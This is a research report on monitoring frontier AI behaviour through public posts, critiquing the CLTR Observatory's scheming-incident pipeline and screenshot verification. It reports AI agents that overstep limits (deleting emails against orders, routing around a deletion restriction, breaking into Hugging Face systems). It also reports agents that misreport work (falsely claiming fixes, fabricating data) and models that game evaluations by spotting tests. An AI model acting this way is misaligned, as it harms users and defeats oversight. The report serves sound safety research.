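# Open-source intelligence on frontier AI behavior: what public posts, forums and logs can and cannot show

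## What is open-source intelligence about AI, and why is it needed?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the practice of collecting and analyzing publicly accessible information to answer a question that someone must act on. "Open" refers to access, not to open-source software. OSINT about artificial intelligence (AI) uses material that anyone can find online, such as screenshots of conversations or the public change logs of software projects, to learn how AI systems behave in ordinary use. Researchers have done this systematically since late 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches the social network X for users' reports of AI systems that deceived them or ignored their instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first results.

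Open-source intelligence is much older than chatbots. Breaking Defense illustrates its early form with a plane-spotter who watches an airbase runway through binoculars. Today an investigator can work out where a missile landed by matching the buildings in a social media video to a commercial satellite image. Policymakers used such images and posts in near real time in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. Under the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's definition, cited in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), the product must also serve a specific intelligence requirement and reach the right audience in time, so a folder of interesting screenshots does not qualify on its own.

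Open-source intelligence is harder to gather on an AI system than on a column of tanks, which strangers can photograph in one place. A single AI model runs in millions of separate private sessions, and usually only the user and the company that operates the model have a record of each one. Outsiders see a session only if somebody publishes it, or if an AI agent (a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending email) leaves something behind in a public place. A skeptic can't check a published session simply by repeating the request, because the same model may answer differently the next time. Bollinger and colleagues point out that an agent on a cloud service leaves traces in billing records and server logs, while one that runs entirely on its owner's computer leaves almost nothing for an outsider to observe.

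### Scheming and loss of control

Most of the work so far looks for scheming, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers. Behavior is covert if the system hides its activities, aims or capabilities from human oversight. They call behavior scheming-related if it is covert or pursues a misaligned goal but not both, or if it might be a precursor of scheming.

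Misalignment alone can happen in full view. In one collected case, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

A chatbot can be covert even when it does what its user wanted. For example, it might answer a tax question correctly but display reasoning that played no part in reaching the answer, which researchers call unfaithful reasoning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of this in public posts, possibly because users have little chance of noticing it.

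A coding agent called CofounderGPT is an example of both together. It repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard when it had not, then made up data so that the fix would appear to work. Even in this case, it is hard to prove that the system was scheming, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that this is true of any individual incident. Their published totals therefore count scheming-related incidents, a much wider class than scheming. Some other writers use "scheming" even more narrowly, for a model that feigns good behavior during training to gain power later.

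"Loss of control" covers an even wider range. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Bollinger and colleagues, reserves the term for systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Bollinger and colleagues prefer to treat it as a matter of degree, using a scale from Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior. The scale runs from "deviation", where harm stays below the level of a national emergency, through severe but containable damage, to permanent loss of control. The deleted emails would be at the very bottom of this scale. The Observatory still counts incidents that small as loss of control, which affects how its figures come across in the press. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases for July 2026, almost twice the figure for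 June. Those were cases of AI systems slipping their users' control, a much weaker criterion than the safety report's.

The term also appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Some warning schemes give special weight to evidence from real use. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, warning level 1 means signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, while isolated incidents in production are enough for level 2.

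### Five sources of evidence

Verma (December 2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Knowledge about deployed systems comes from five sources: laboratory tests, companies' own monitoring, incident databases, mandatory reports and public traces.

In a laboratory test, researchers put a model in a situation they designed and record what it does. They can repeat the test, change one detail at a time and finish before the model reaches the public. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) notes that such evaluations find scheming behaviors in existing models. However, the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

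The companies that operate the models see far more than any laboratory. Only they can say how many uses went well for each one that went badly, a number known as the denominator. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior, according to an Axios report relayed by the newsletter writer Parekh in *AI* (2026). But companies can miss incidents when their monitors are switched off. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* reports that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and that OpenAI did not realize for several days that its own agents were responsible. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports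 that OpenAI had monitors that read the models' written reasoning and would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion, but had not switched them on for these evaluations.

This was a test, not customer use, so it is weak evidence of how closely OpenAI watches its customers' sessions. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. That is more worrying for anyone who relies on company monitoring. An outsider cannot tell an undiscovered incident from an undisclosed one.

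Incident databases catalogue AI failures and harms, mostly from news reports. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May through July 2026. The OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. These catalogues are public and cover every industry and developer, but they depend heavily on what the press reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the press covers deaths and moving human stories but usually ignores technical failures that kill nobody. Some entries also appear only weeks or months after the event.

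Mandatory reporting laws compel companies to disclose what they might prefer to keep private, which outside researchers cannot do. But the reports can be slow. The EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need the information within hours or even minutes. Companies can also report only what they have noticed. Matias and Zhang, responding to new regulation in New York State, add that open models, which anyone can download and run, and the agents built on them urgently need their own independent incident reporting.

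Open-source intelligence (OSINT) uses public traces, which are whatever users or agents leave in view. Researchers can collect them without anyone's permission, for all developers at once, and potentially within minutes of a post. But these traces show only what somebody published or an agent left behind. They don't show how many interactions took place in total, so researchers can't turn a count of posts into a rate.

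### Why tests do not settle how systems behave in use

A model may recognize that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put this awareness at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py", which might contain a scoring program. Hobbhahn also reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they injected it. This is a good reason to suspect that a clean test result makes a model look better behaved than it is.

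Artificial scenarios can also exaggerate the danger. Critics, including some of the people who ran the experiments, have objected that the test environments are too simple and that some prompts invite a model to act as an evil AI. A laboratory finding can therefore understate or exaggerate the danger, and readers can't tell which from the finding alone.

A model's capabilities also differ from its tendencies, which researchers call propensities. If an experimenter tells a model to reach a goal by any means and gives it a chance to cheat, the result may show that the model can cheat, but not how often it would cheat when an accountant asks it to sort invoices.

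Tests of a model on its own also leave out the old software, hurried staff and generous access rights that an agent encounters inside a company. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

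Evidence from real use directly answers the objection that scenarios are artificial, since nobody designed the situation to provoke bad behavior. It does less to answer the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues, 2025), which compares research on scheming to the failed attempts to teach language to apes. The paper asks researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and avoid unwarranted language about a system's mind. This criticism also applies to a screenshot from a stranger, which is an anecdote with no control condition. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept part of this criticism and propose that incidents from real use should supply hypotheses for later experiments.

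They also claim that real-world observations avoid the problem of test awareness, though their own material complicates this a little. In several posts, a model in ordinary use mistook the conversation for a test and adjusted its behavior. In one, Google's Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it needed to "crush this" in case the user was testing it.

### Where the public evidence comes from

The Observatory works with transcripts, which are records of what a user and an AI system wrote or did. The most common public form is a post with a screenshot. Screenshots can show a chat or an agent working in a programmer's command window, and the person posting often explains what went wrong. A share link is a web address, created by the chatbot's service, that displays a saved conversation. It typically preserves much more of the exchange than a screenshot can.

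Forum threads, such as those on Reddit, also include replies from other users, who may ask for missing context or describe the same problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that searching Reddit and other platforms would turn up many more incidents than searching X alone.

Code repositories are public sites, mainly GitHub, where programmers store software with a dated record of every change and the discussion around it. AI agents now work there directly. In the highest-scoring incident in the CLTR study, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. Sometimes agents' behavior is publicly visible without any user reporting it. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) describes a cybersecurity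 exercise in which one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

Public wikis also keep earlier versions of each page, with the time of every edit and the account that made it, so an agent that edits pages leaves a record of its edits. Donated chat datasets contain conversations that users agreed to let researchers record and release. They include the dull sessions that nobody would bother to post, so they help correct the impression that screenshots give.

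Researchers can also combine these materials. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 18 incidents from METR's own tests and 24 from public sources. METR had an AI agent search public documents for the public incidents, and believes most of them occurred in real use.

### Looking for scheming outside the laboratory

In 2025, AI safety researchers proposed searching for scheming in real deployments. They addressed the plan mainly to developers, who already store records of their models' work. A company would start with its own internal use and gather at least a million runs. It would search them for telltale words such as "sabotage" and have a cheap language model give each run a suspicion score from 1 to 100. Staff would read the highest-scoring runs first, and if those looked harmless, they could stop for a few months. Open refusals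 would not count as scheming, because they are not covert. To protect privacy, the company would begin with records without access restrictions and include sensitive cases only in redacted or summarized form.

The plan would measure the base rate of scheming, meaning the share of all runs in which a model schemes. The proposal's guess was perhaps one run in 10,000, whereas one in a million had seemed plausible in the summer of 2024. This hundredfold revision within months suggests how little anyone knew about the rate.

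All of this depends on companies being willing to look and to publish what they find. CLTR's Tommy Shaffer Shane and Jess Whittlestone argue that outsiders can run an open-source monitoring effort without classified intelligence, regulatory powers or cooperation from AI developers, according to a summary by Bollinger and colleagues. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that partnerships with companies can run into legal or commercial obstacles. Another reason for independent monitoring is that a company has little incentive to watch its competitors' models. Bollinger and colleagues doubt that either companies or governments have enough incentive to watch all models and share what they learn.

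The CLTR study tested this argument. Its pipeline of automated filters found 698 scheming-related incidents in posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026, so outsiders can evidently find such material without a company's help. However, they can't calculate a base rate, because only the companies have records of how many sessions were uneventful. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human rights investigation, concluded that detecting the more severe forms of loss of control will probably require some industry data, particularly deployment logs and data on computing infrastructure. They support building open-source monitoring now, but describe it as "complementary, not primary".

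## How are millions of posts turned into a count of incidents?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3,391,950 posts from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, about 22,000 a day, and reduced them to 698 incidents. A person spending ten seconds on each post would need more than 9,000 hours, so language models did nearly all of the reading. The pipeline has four stages: a keyword search, a quick screen by a cheap model, a closer reading by a stronger model, and a merging step so that each event counts once.

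| Stage | What remains | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts collected | 3,391,950 | – |
| Screen | "Incident reports" | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scoring | Reports scoring 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Merging | Incidents | 698 | 78% |

The researchers call any post that passes the screen an "incident report", whether or not it is credible. Fewer than 1 in 200 of these reports later scored 5 or more.

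### The search and the screen

To match the search, a post had to mention AI, include an image or a share link, and contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock. The researchers required an image or link because they wanted transcripts, not just complaints.

The search used more than 1,000 scheming keywords, mostly variations on 175 base terms. Some are technical, such as "sandbag" and "reward hacking", and others are ordinary words such as "lie", "problem", "plan" and "mess". The reaction terms include "yikes", "skynet" and a skull emoji. Because many of these words are so common, most of the matching posts were bound to be irrelevant. The list also has gaps. It contains "delete" and "destroy" but not "wipe", so the search might have missed a screenshot captioned "Codex wiped my repo".

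A fast, low-cost language model then rated each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high. "Low" covered jokes and vague worries, and "medium" meant a specific and unexpected behavior with little evidence or context. "High" meant a description or evidence of an AI system acting deceptively, autonomously or against its user's wishes. The researchers wanted high recall, which means catching as many of the genuine incidents as possible, even if many irrelevant posts also got through, so they instructed the model, "When in doubt, rate it higher."

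Leniency makes sense at this stage because the next model can reject a bad post but can't recover one the screen discarded. Still, the screen may have been stricter than this instruction suggests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the 183,420 surviving posts in the words that define "high", which implies that the "medium" posts were dropped. They report no check on the 3.2 million discarded posts, so the screen's recall is unknown.

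### Scoring from 0 to 9

Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model made by Anthropic, then read each surviving post along with its images. It copied out any conversation visible in a screenshot, summarized the reported behavior in a sentence or two, and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. It rated harm and novelty separately, but these ratings did not affect whether a post counted, so a chatbot that invented ticket numbers and a coding agent that destroyed a company's production infrastructure each added one to the total.

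The prompt lists common false positives for the model to exclude or mark down heavily:

- ordinary factual errors
- refusals that work as the developer intended
- complaints about political bias
- behavior that the user deliberately provoked
- role-play about machine consciousness
- advertising and jokes

It also tells the model to give a lower score to implausible evidence, as a partial safeguard against fakes. A post from a laboratory test could normally score at most 5, and the researchers later removed any incident classified as experimental.

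A post needs a score of at least 5 to count. In one incident from the study, an AI system recognized that a restriction stopped it from deleting files, so it found another way to delete them. The study doesn't give this incident's score, but the rubric suggests how different versions of the post would score.

Suppose the screenshot showed only the deletion, and the restriction appeared only in the user's caption. The post would get a 4, because the behavior would be unusual but the system might plausibly have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

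If the screenshot also showed the system running into the restriction and choosing a way around it, a scheming-related explanation would be more plausible than a mundane error, and the post would meet the requirement for a 5. It would stay at 5 if much of the session was missing or the behavior was minor. It could reach 6 with strong evidence of a single unexpected action.

To score a 7, the post would need a clear transcript, a share link or a detailed screenshot that would concern a skeptical expert. The behavior would also have to be more serious, such as the system working through several steps to defeat the restriction or hiding the deletion from its user.

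The score therefore combines how good the evidence is with how serious the behavior was. A 5 can mean solid proof of something trivial or incomplete proof of something alarming. The score is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it still helps a researcher decide what to read first.

The choice of threshold has a large effect on the total:

| Score | Incidents with this score | Total if this were the threshold |
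|---|---|---|
| 5 | 516 | 698 |
| 6 | 152 | 182 |
| 7 | 29 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. If Claude Opus 4.6 scored every post one point too high, correcting the scores would leave only 182 incidents. The total would rise if the scores were one point too low, but readers can't tell by how much because Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not publish how many posts scored 4.

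The researchers tried to prevent generous scoring. They told the model to choose the lower score in uncertain cases, and to assume a mundane error when error and scheming were hard to tell apart. But a model doesn't always follow its instructions. The prompt required a score of 0 for any post without a transcript, yet one of the study's showcased incidents, in which an agent published malicious software packages, came from a post that showed an email exchange instead. The researchers point this out themselves and think the exchange is authentic, so the mistake may have been harmless in this case.

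### Merging posts about the same event

The 895 high-scoring posts included many that retold the same story. The researchers merged them in three steps, a process known as deduplication.

The first step compares the short summaries that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. A program turns each summary into a list of numbers, with one number for each word or pair of neighboring words. The number is larger if the word appears often in that summary and smaller if many other summaries contain it too. "Agent" therefore counts for little and "matplotlib" for a lot. The program then measures how alike two lists $a$ and $b$ are with cosine similarity:

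$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Similarity is 1 when two summaries use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. The program grouped posts whose average similarity was at least 0.45, turning 895 posts into 809 groups.

People also describe the same event in very different words, so the second step merged groups that shared a product and an action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data". Two groups also needed an average similarity of at least 0.15, and all their posts had to fall within 60 days. This produced 119 more merges and left 690 groups.

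This step can join unrelated events. If group A merges with group B, and B with C, all three become one incident even when A and C are months apart. The third step was therefore a review of every group with three or more posts. The study describes this review as manual, but its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for "Manual review", so the model that scored the posts seems to have done at least part of the review too.

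The review made three corrections. It joined two groups that both described the matplotlib agent and its angry blog post. It split a group of six posts about Claude deleting data into six incidents, because they involved different users and files, from a bookmark collection to a Downloads folder. It also split a group of five posts about Replit, a company that makes an AI coding tool, into five incidents. These changes raised the count by eight, to 698.

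Merging matters most for stories that go viral. The OpenClaw email deletion drew 112 high-scoring posts in 17 days, one in eight of all the posts that reached the threshold. These were merged into a single incident. Otherwise, one person's experience would have looked like many separate email deletions.

Merging had little effect outside the viral stories. The appendix lists eight large groups of posts that the review left unchanged. Together with the matplotlib story, they cover 161 posts and nine incidents. The remaining 734 posts became 689 incidents, a reduction of only 45, so at least 644 of the 698 incidents (92%) are based on a single post.

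### Does the merging hold up?

The appendix describes the five Replit posts in enough detail to check the decision to split them:

| Date of post | What the post describes |
|---|---|
| October 21 | Deletion of a production database during a code freeze |
| December 2 | A round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents |
| December 21 | "A later report of the production database deletion" |
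| December 29 | Replit's agent wiping a codebase during a test run and lying about it |
| January 22 | "A follow-up report of the codebase wipe" |

By these descriptions, the December 21 post reports the October 21 event again, and the January post reports the December 29 event again. The five incidents are therefore two events, each counted twice, and a round-up post that summarizes rather than reports a single event.

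Even the database deletion may not belong in the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite a July 2025 Fortune article about Replit's tool wiping a company's database. The October post appears to describe the same event, almost three months later. If so, only one of the five incidents took place during the study period.

The review justified splitting the Replit posts partly by their 93-day span, because it treated any span over 60 days as a sign of separate events. But it counted 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home folder as one incident, even though they spanned 90 days. That may well be correct, since people often retell a good story months later, and the same reasoning would have kept some of the Replit posts together.

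These errors are small and push the count in opposite directions. Correcting the Replit group would remove three or four of the 698 incidents. There may be other errors, since the review did not cover pairs of posts, and nobody reports a systematic search for duplicates among the hundreds of ungrouped posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the true number of unique incidents could be slightly higher or lower.

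A bigger source of confusion is that different organizations count different things. The OECD's incident monitor groups news articles, so it created one entry for the press coverage of the Observatory's July 2026 figures. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is therefore one incident in the OECD's catalogue and more than 300 in the Observatory's. Neither number is wrong, but the two totals can't be meaningfully compared.

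### How closely the model agrees with people

Most incidents rest on one post and one model's judgment of it, so the accuracy of the scoring matters more than the merging. To test the scoring, the researchers picked 52 posts, some that showed the behaviors they were looking for and others that matched the search terms but showed nothing relevant. Two expert reviewers scored every post with the same rubric. The researchers took the average as the consensus, and the reviewers discussed any post on which they differed by more than two points. Nine language models then scored each post three times.

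The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic for ratings that have a natural order. It treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much less serious than one between 0 and 7, and it corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of posts that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share that would get those two scores if each rater kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. The fraction compares the average squared disagreement with the amount expected by chance. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement.

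For example, suppose Ana scores four posts 0, 2, 4 and 7, and Ben scores the same posts 0, 2, 5 and 7. They differ by one point on one post, so their average squared disagreement is 1/4, or 0.25. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference over all 16 ways to pair one of Ana's scores with one of Ben's, which is 224/16, or 14. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/14, or about 0.98.

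That is almost perfect agreement. But with a threshold of 5, Ana finds one incident and Ben finds two. A disagreement between 4 and 5 barely lowers kappa, although that boundary decides the count. A high kappa shows that two raters put posts in a similar order, which is useful for choosing what to investigate, but it doesn't show that they would count the same number of incidents.

In the CLTR test, the two reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the best result of the nine models. It was also the most consistent when rescoring the same post, at 0.98, though a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Averaging its scores with a second model's brought no improvement.

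The researchers say that the model exceeded the agreement between humans. This is true of the two numbers, but the comparison favors the model. An average of two reviewers is more reliable than either reviewer alone, because some of their individual errors cancel out. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the reviewers err independently, a third reviewer of the same quality would agree with the average at about

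$$\frac{0.70}{\sqrt{(1+0.70)/2}} \approx 0.76$$

So Claude Opus 4.6 performed about as well as another expert would have. That is a good result for a program that has to read 183,420 posts, but it doesn't show that the model is better than people.

The sample is also small. Under the same rough assumption, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.63 to 0.86 for the model's score of 0.77 and about 0.53 to 0.82 for the reviewers' 0.70, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose the best of nine models and reported its score on the same 52 posts, so some of its lead may come from a chance fit to those posts.

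In a comparable test, MIT had two reviewers classify 10 reports from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement scores were only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at classifying that risk level before the researchers improved the prompt. MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. It plans a larger study and a separate set of human-reviewed incidents, because it used the original sample to refine its instructions.

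### What 52 chosen posts cannot show

Readers of the headline figure mainly want to know how many of the 698 incidents are genuine, but the validation can't show this, even with a higher kappa.

A false positive, in this context, is a post that scored 5 or more although a careful reviewer using the same rubric would have scored it lower. The false positive rate is the share of all the irrelevant posts that end up above the threshold by mistake. Because almost all of the 183,420 posts were irrelevant, even a tiny rate produces a lot of errors. At a rate of 0.2%, the calculation is

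$$183{,}420 \times 0.002 \approx 367$$

The 367 false reports would be 41% of the 895 high-scoring posts. Their share could be larger after merging, since unrelated mistakes seldom describe the same event. If none of them were merged, they would make up more than half of the 698 incidents.

Nobody has measured the real error rate, and 0.2% is only an illustration. The rate may be lower, because the prompt is strict and many of the irrelevant posts were probably easy to reject. But for nine out of ten high-scoring posts to be genuine, the model would have to be wrong about fewer than one irrelevant post in 2,000 (0.05%).

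A test with 52 posts is far too small to detect errors this rare. If the researchers had drawn 52 irrelevant posts at random and the true false positive rate were $p$, the chance of the model making no mistakes would be $(1-p)^{52}$. This chance stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 5.6%, so even a perfect score would be compatible with any rate below that. A rate of 5.6% would mean more than 10,000 false reports, but only 895 posts reached the threshold in total. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a pipeline whose incidents are all genuine from one whose incidents are all false.

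We can infer even less about the rate from the actual 52 posts, because the researchers chose them to include examples of every behavior they had identified. Genuine cases were therefore probably far more common in the test than in the stream of posts from X. Mixing obvious incidents with obvious non-incidents also tends to raise kappa, since the scores are spread widely and chance agreement is low. The difficult posts are those near the threshold, and the study doesn't report how the model did on them.

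The Observatory's totals have grown. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported in August that the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far that year. If the Observatory still uses a similar scoring process, the unknown false positive rate affects that larger figure too.

### A better test

The best remedy is to audit a random sample of posts from above and below the threshold. Reviewers would score the posts without seeing the model's scores, and the sample would exclude any posts used to choose the model or write the prompt.

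The audit would measure what share of the reports above the threshold is genuine. A random sample of 200 from the 895 would estimate this share to within about seven percentage points. One reviewer could check all 895 in about 75 hours, at five minutes per post. The researchers should report the results for each score separately, because the 516 incidents that scored 5 are likely to be weaker than the 30 that scored 7 or 8. The researchers read through incidents but concentrated on those with particularly high scores or behaviors of special interest, so their reading can't replace a random sample.

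The audit would look for missed incidents among posts below the threshold. Reviewers should read a large share of the posts that scored 3 or 4, where mistakes are most likely, and a smaller share of the rest. They should also sample the 3.2 million posts that the first screen discarded. If 1 in 5,000 of those contained a real incident, the screen would have missed about 640, nearly as many as the study found. So the true count could be much higher than 698, as well as much lower.

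Other researchers have proposed or used parts of this approach. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, which asked AI developers to search their own records, proposed that someone with access to the original record check whether a serious flag was a false positive. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a scheming detector's false positive that the researchers discovered only when they read the transcripts by hand. They also set aside 35 hand-labeled transcripts as a blind test for a separate classifier, which matched every label. This is a better test than choosing and judging a model on the same posts, though 35 transcripts are again too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

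### What the researchers want the data for

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some of their reports may be misleading, but argue that the data are still good enough to suggest hypotheses, follow trends, inform policy with credible individual cases, and alert emergency responders to sudden spikes. They compare their work to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in Britain report suspected reactions to medicines. Those reports are worth analyzing together even though no one can guarantee that each one is right.

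This argument is convincing for hypotheses. One screenshot appeared to show Claude trying to use its hidden reasoning to deceive a second model that summarized that reasoning for the user. The researchers couldn't verify the screenshot, but they could propose an experiment to test whether one model will mislead another in this way. If the screenshot is fake, they will have wasted some laboratory time.

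Alerts can tolerate errors for a similar reason. If posts about an agent deleting databases suddenly multiply, an official can ask the developer about them. A false alarm leads to a few unnecessary phone calls, while missing a real problem could be much worse, so it is reasonable to accept quite a few false positives.

The case is weaker for the total of 698, because people quote it without checking the posts behind it. The reported 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents depends on the same unaudited scores. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they intended the scores as a relative signal for deciding what to investigate, not as an absolute measure of severity or likelihood. But counting every post that scores 5 or more treats 5 as an absolute standard of evidence, and only an audit could show whether the posts meet that standard.

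## How can one tell whether a screenshot of an AI conversation is real?

Bollinger and colleagues rate transcripts posted by users as easy to collect and highly valuable for detecting loss of control. That value depends on the transcripts being real. Even a full audit of the Observatory's scores would miss a good forgery, because the reviewers would be looking at the same picture as the model. A checker has to find out whether the AI system really produced the words, and whether the post leaves out something that would change their meaning. (An authentic transcript may still not show scheming, which is a separate question.)

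### How a transcript can mislead

The easiest way to forge a screenshot is with a desktop browser's developer tools, which let users change the text of any page on their own screen. Someone can open a real chat, replace the chatbot's reply with a threat and take a screenshot, without any image editing. The fonts and buttons will be correct because they come from the real page.

Fake-chat websites are even simpler to use. The user types both sides of a conversation, and the site displays them in the style of a chosen app. Image generators can also draw an entire chat window from a description or change one line in an existing screenshot.

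A transcript can also mislead when every word in it is genuine. A user could type "Reply with exactly this sentence: I have copied myself to another server" and then crop out the request. The request could instead be in an earlier message, an attached file or the custom instructions that a user sets for all future chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, replies may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail.

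Many omissions are innocent. People crop a screenshot to fit a phone screen or hide a client's name, or they forget that they once told the chatbot to be sarcastic. When Gemini wrote that it needed to "crush this", for example, the user had apparently asked for a mocking tone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues noticed the request and thought it was unrelated, but a reader who didn't know about it couldn't have considered whether it was related.

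### Can people or software spot a fake by looking?

Tests published in 2026 suggest that neither people nor software can reliably tell whether such a screenshot is real. For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 images that look like evidence, including official notices, receipts and chat windows. Twenty university students judged 100 of these and 100 real images, with five students looking at each image. By majority vote, they caught 63% of the fakes but also rejected 27% of the real images.

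When most screenshots are real, those false alarms can outnumber the fakes caught. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posted screenshots are fake. A panel as accurate as the students would flag 63 of the fakes and 243 of the 900 real ones, so almost four in five of the flagged screenshots would be real. People may be even more suspicious of other material. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of images offered as legal evidence, lay people rejected 51.3% of the real receipts and lists.

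Software tends to make the opposite mistake, accepting fakes as real. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detection methods on 20,000 text-heavy images, about 80% of them screen images. No method judged more than 80% of the images correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 98.8% of the real images but caught only 50.9% of the fakes.

A detector that works well on one set of images can also fail on another. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on a collection that included 1,000 generated screenshots of app interfaces. Four of them each caught fewer than 17% of all the fakes. The fifth, NPR, which looks for patterns that image generators leave between neighboring pixels, caught 81%. In the *TextFake* test, however, NPR caught only 24.7% of the fakes. *TextFake* used several image generators rather than one and re-saved every image as a compressed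 JPEG. Wang, Wang and colleagues found NPR highly sensitive to JPEG compression, which may explain part of the difference. Social media sites usually compress uploaded images, so NPR might do poorly on screenshots from X.

Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored the Observatory's posts in the CLTR study, whether each image was AI-generated. It identified 69.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the real images. But it identified only 46% of the fake platform interfaces, the category that includes chat windows. The CLTR prompt asked the model to judge whether the evidence was plausible, not whether the image was AI-generated, so it may well have caught a smaller share of fakes in that study.

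All of these figures are for images generated entirely by a model. Small edits can be harder to detect. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) tested detectors on digitally created documents in which AI had changed sensitive fields, and many did little better than guessing. Changing one line of a genuine chat screenshot is a similar task. If the forger edited the page text in a browser before taking the screenshot, an image detector has nothing to find, because the browser drew every pixel in the normal way.

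Zooming in on a suspicious screenshot can still expose a fake. A checklist in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) includes blurred or garbled labels, faint second copies of icons and duplicated menu bars. Such defects are a good reason to doubt a screenshot, but their absence is weak evidence that it is real. When AI judges in the *SynCred-Bench* test mistook a fake for a real image, 66.1% of their explanations cited its structured layout and 61.1% cited familiar interface features, both of which are easy to forge.

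### A verification procedure

A checker therefore needs evidence from outside the picture. The first steps are cheap and also urgent, because posts and share links can disappear.

1. Find the first poster. Searching for a distinctive phrase or for the image itself can lead back to the earliest copy, which may show parts of the conversation that later copies cropped out. This establishes who claims to have had the conversation. If the first poster presented it as a joke, the inquiry can usually stop there.

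2. Get the share link or the raw log, and save a copy immediately. A link shows that the service stored the text. A raw log is the file in which an agent's software records messages and commands, and it often contains far more than a screenshot. In one CLTR incident, Claude apparently wrote itself a message ending "Please deploy", deployed a website and then blamed the user for the message. A screenshot can't settle who wrote that line, but a log that records the origin of each message might. However, a log on the user's own computer is a file that the user can edit.

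3. Check the interface and model name against the date. A screenshot that supposedly dates from March can't show a model released in April. A mismatch like this can disprove a report, but a match adds little, since a forger can start from the current page. An unfamiliar button isn't proof of forgery either, because companies often try new designs on some of their users.

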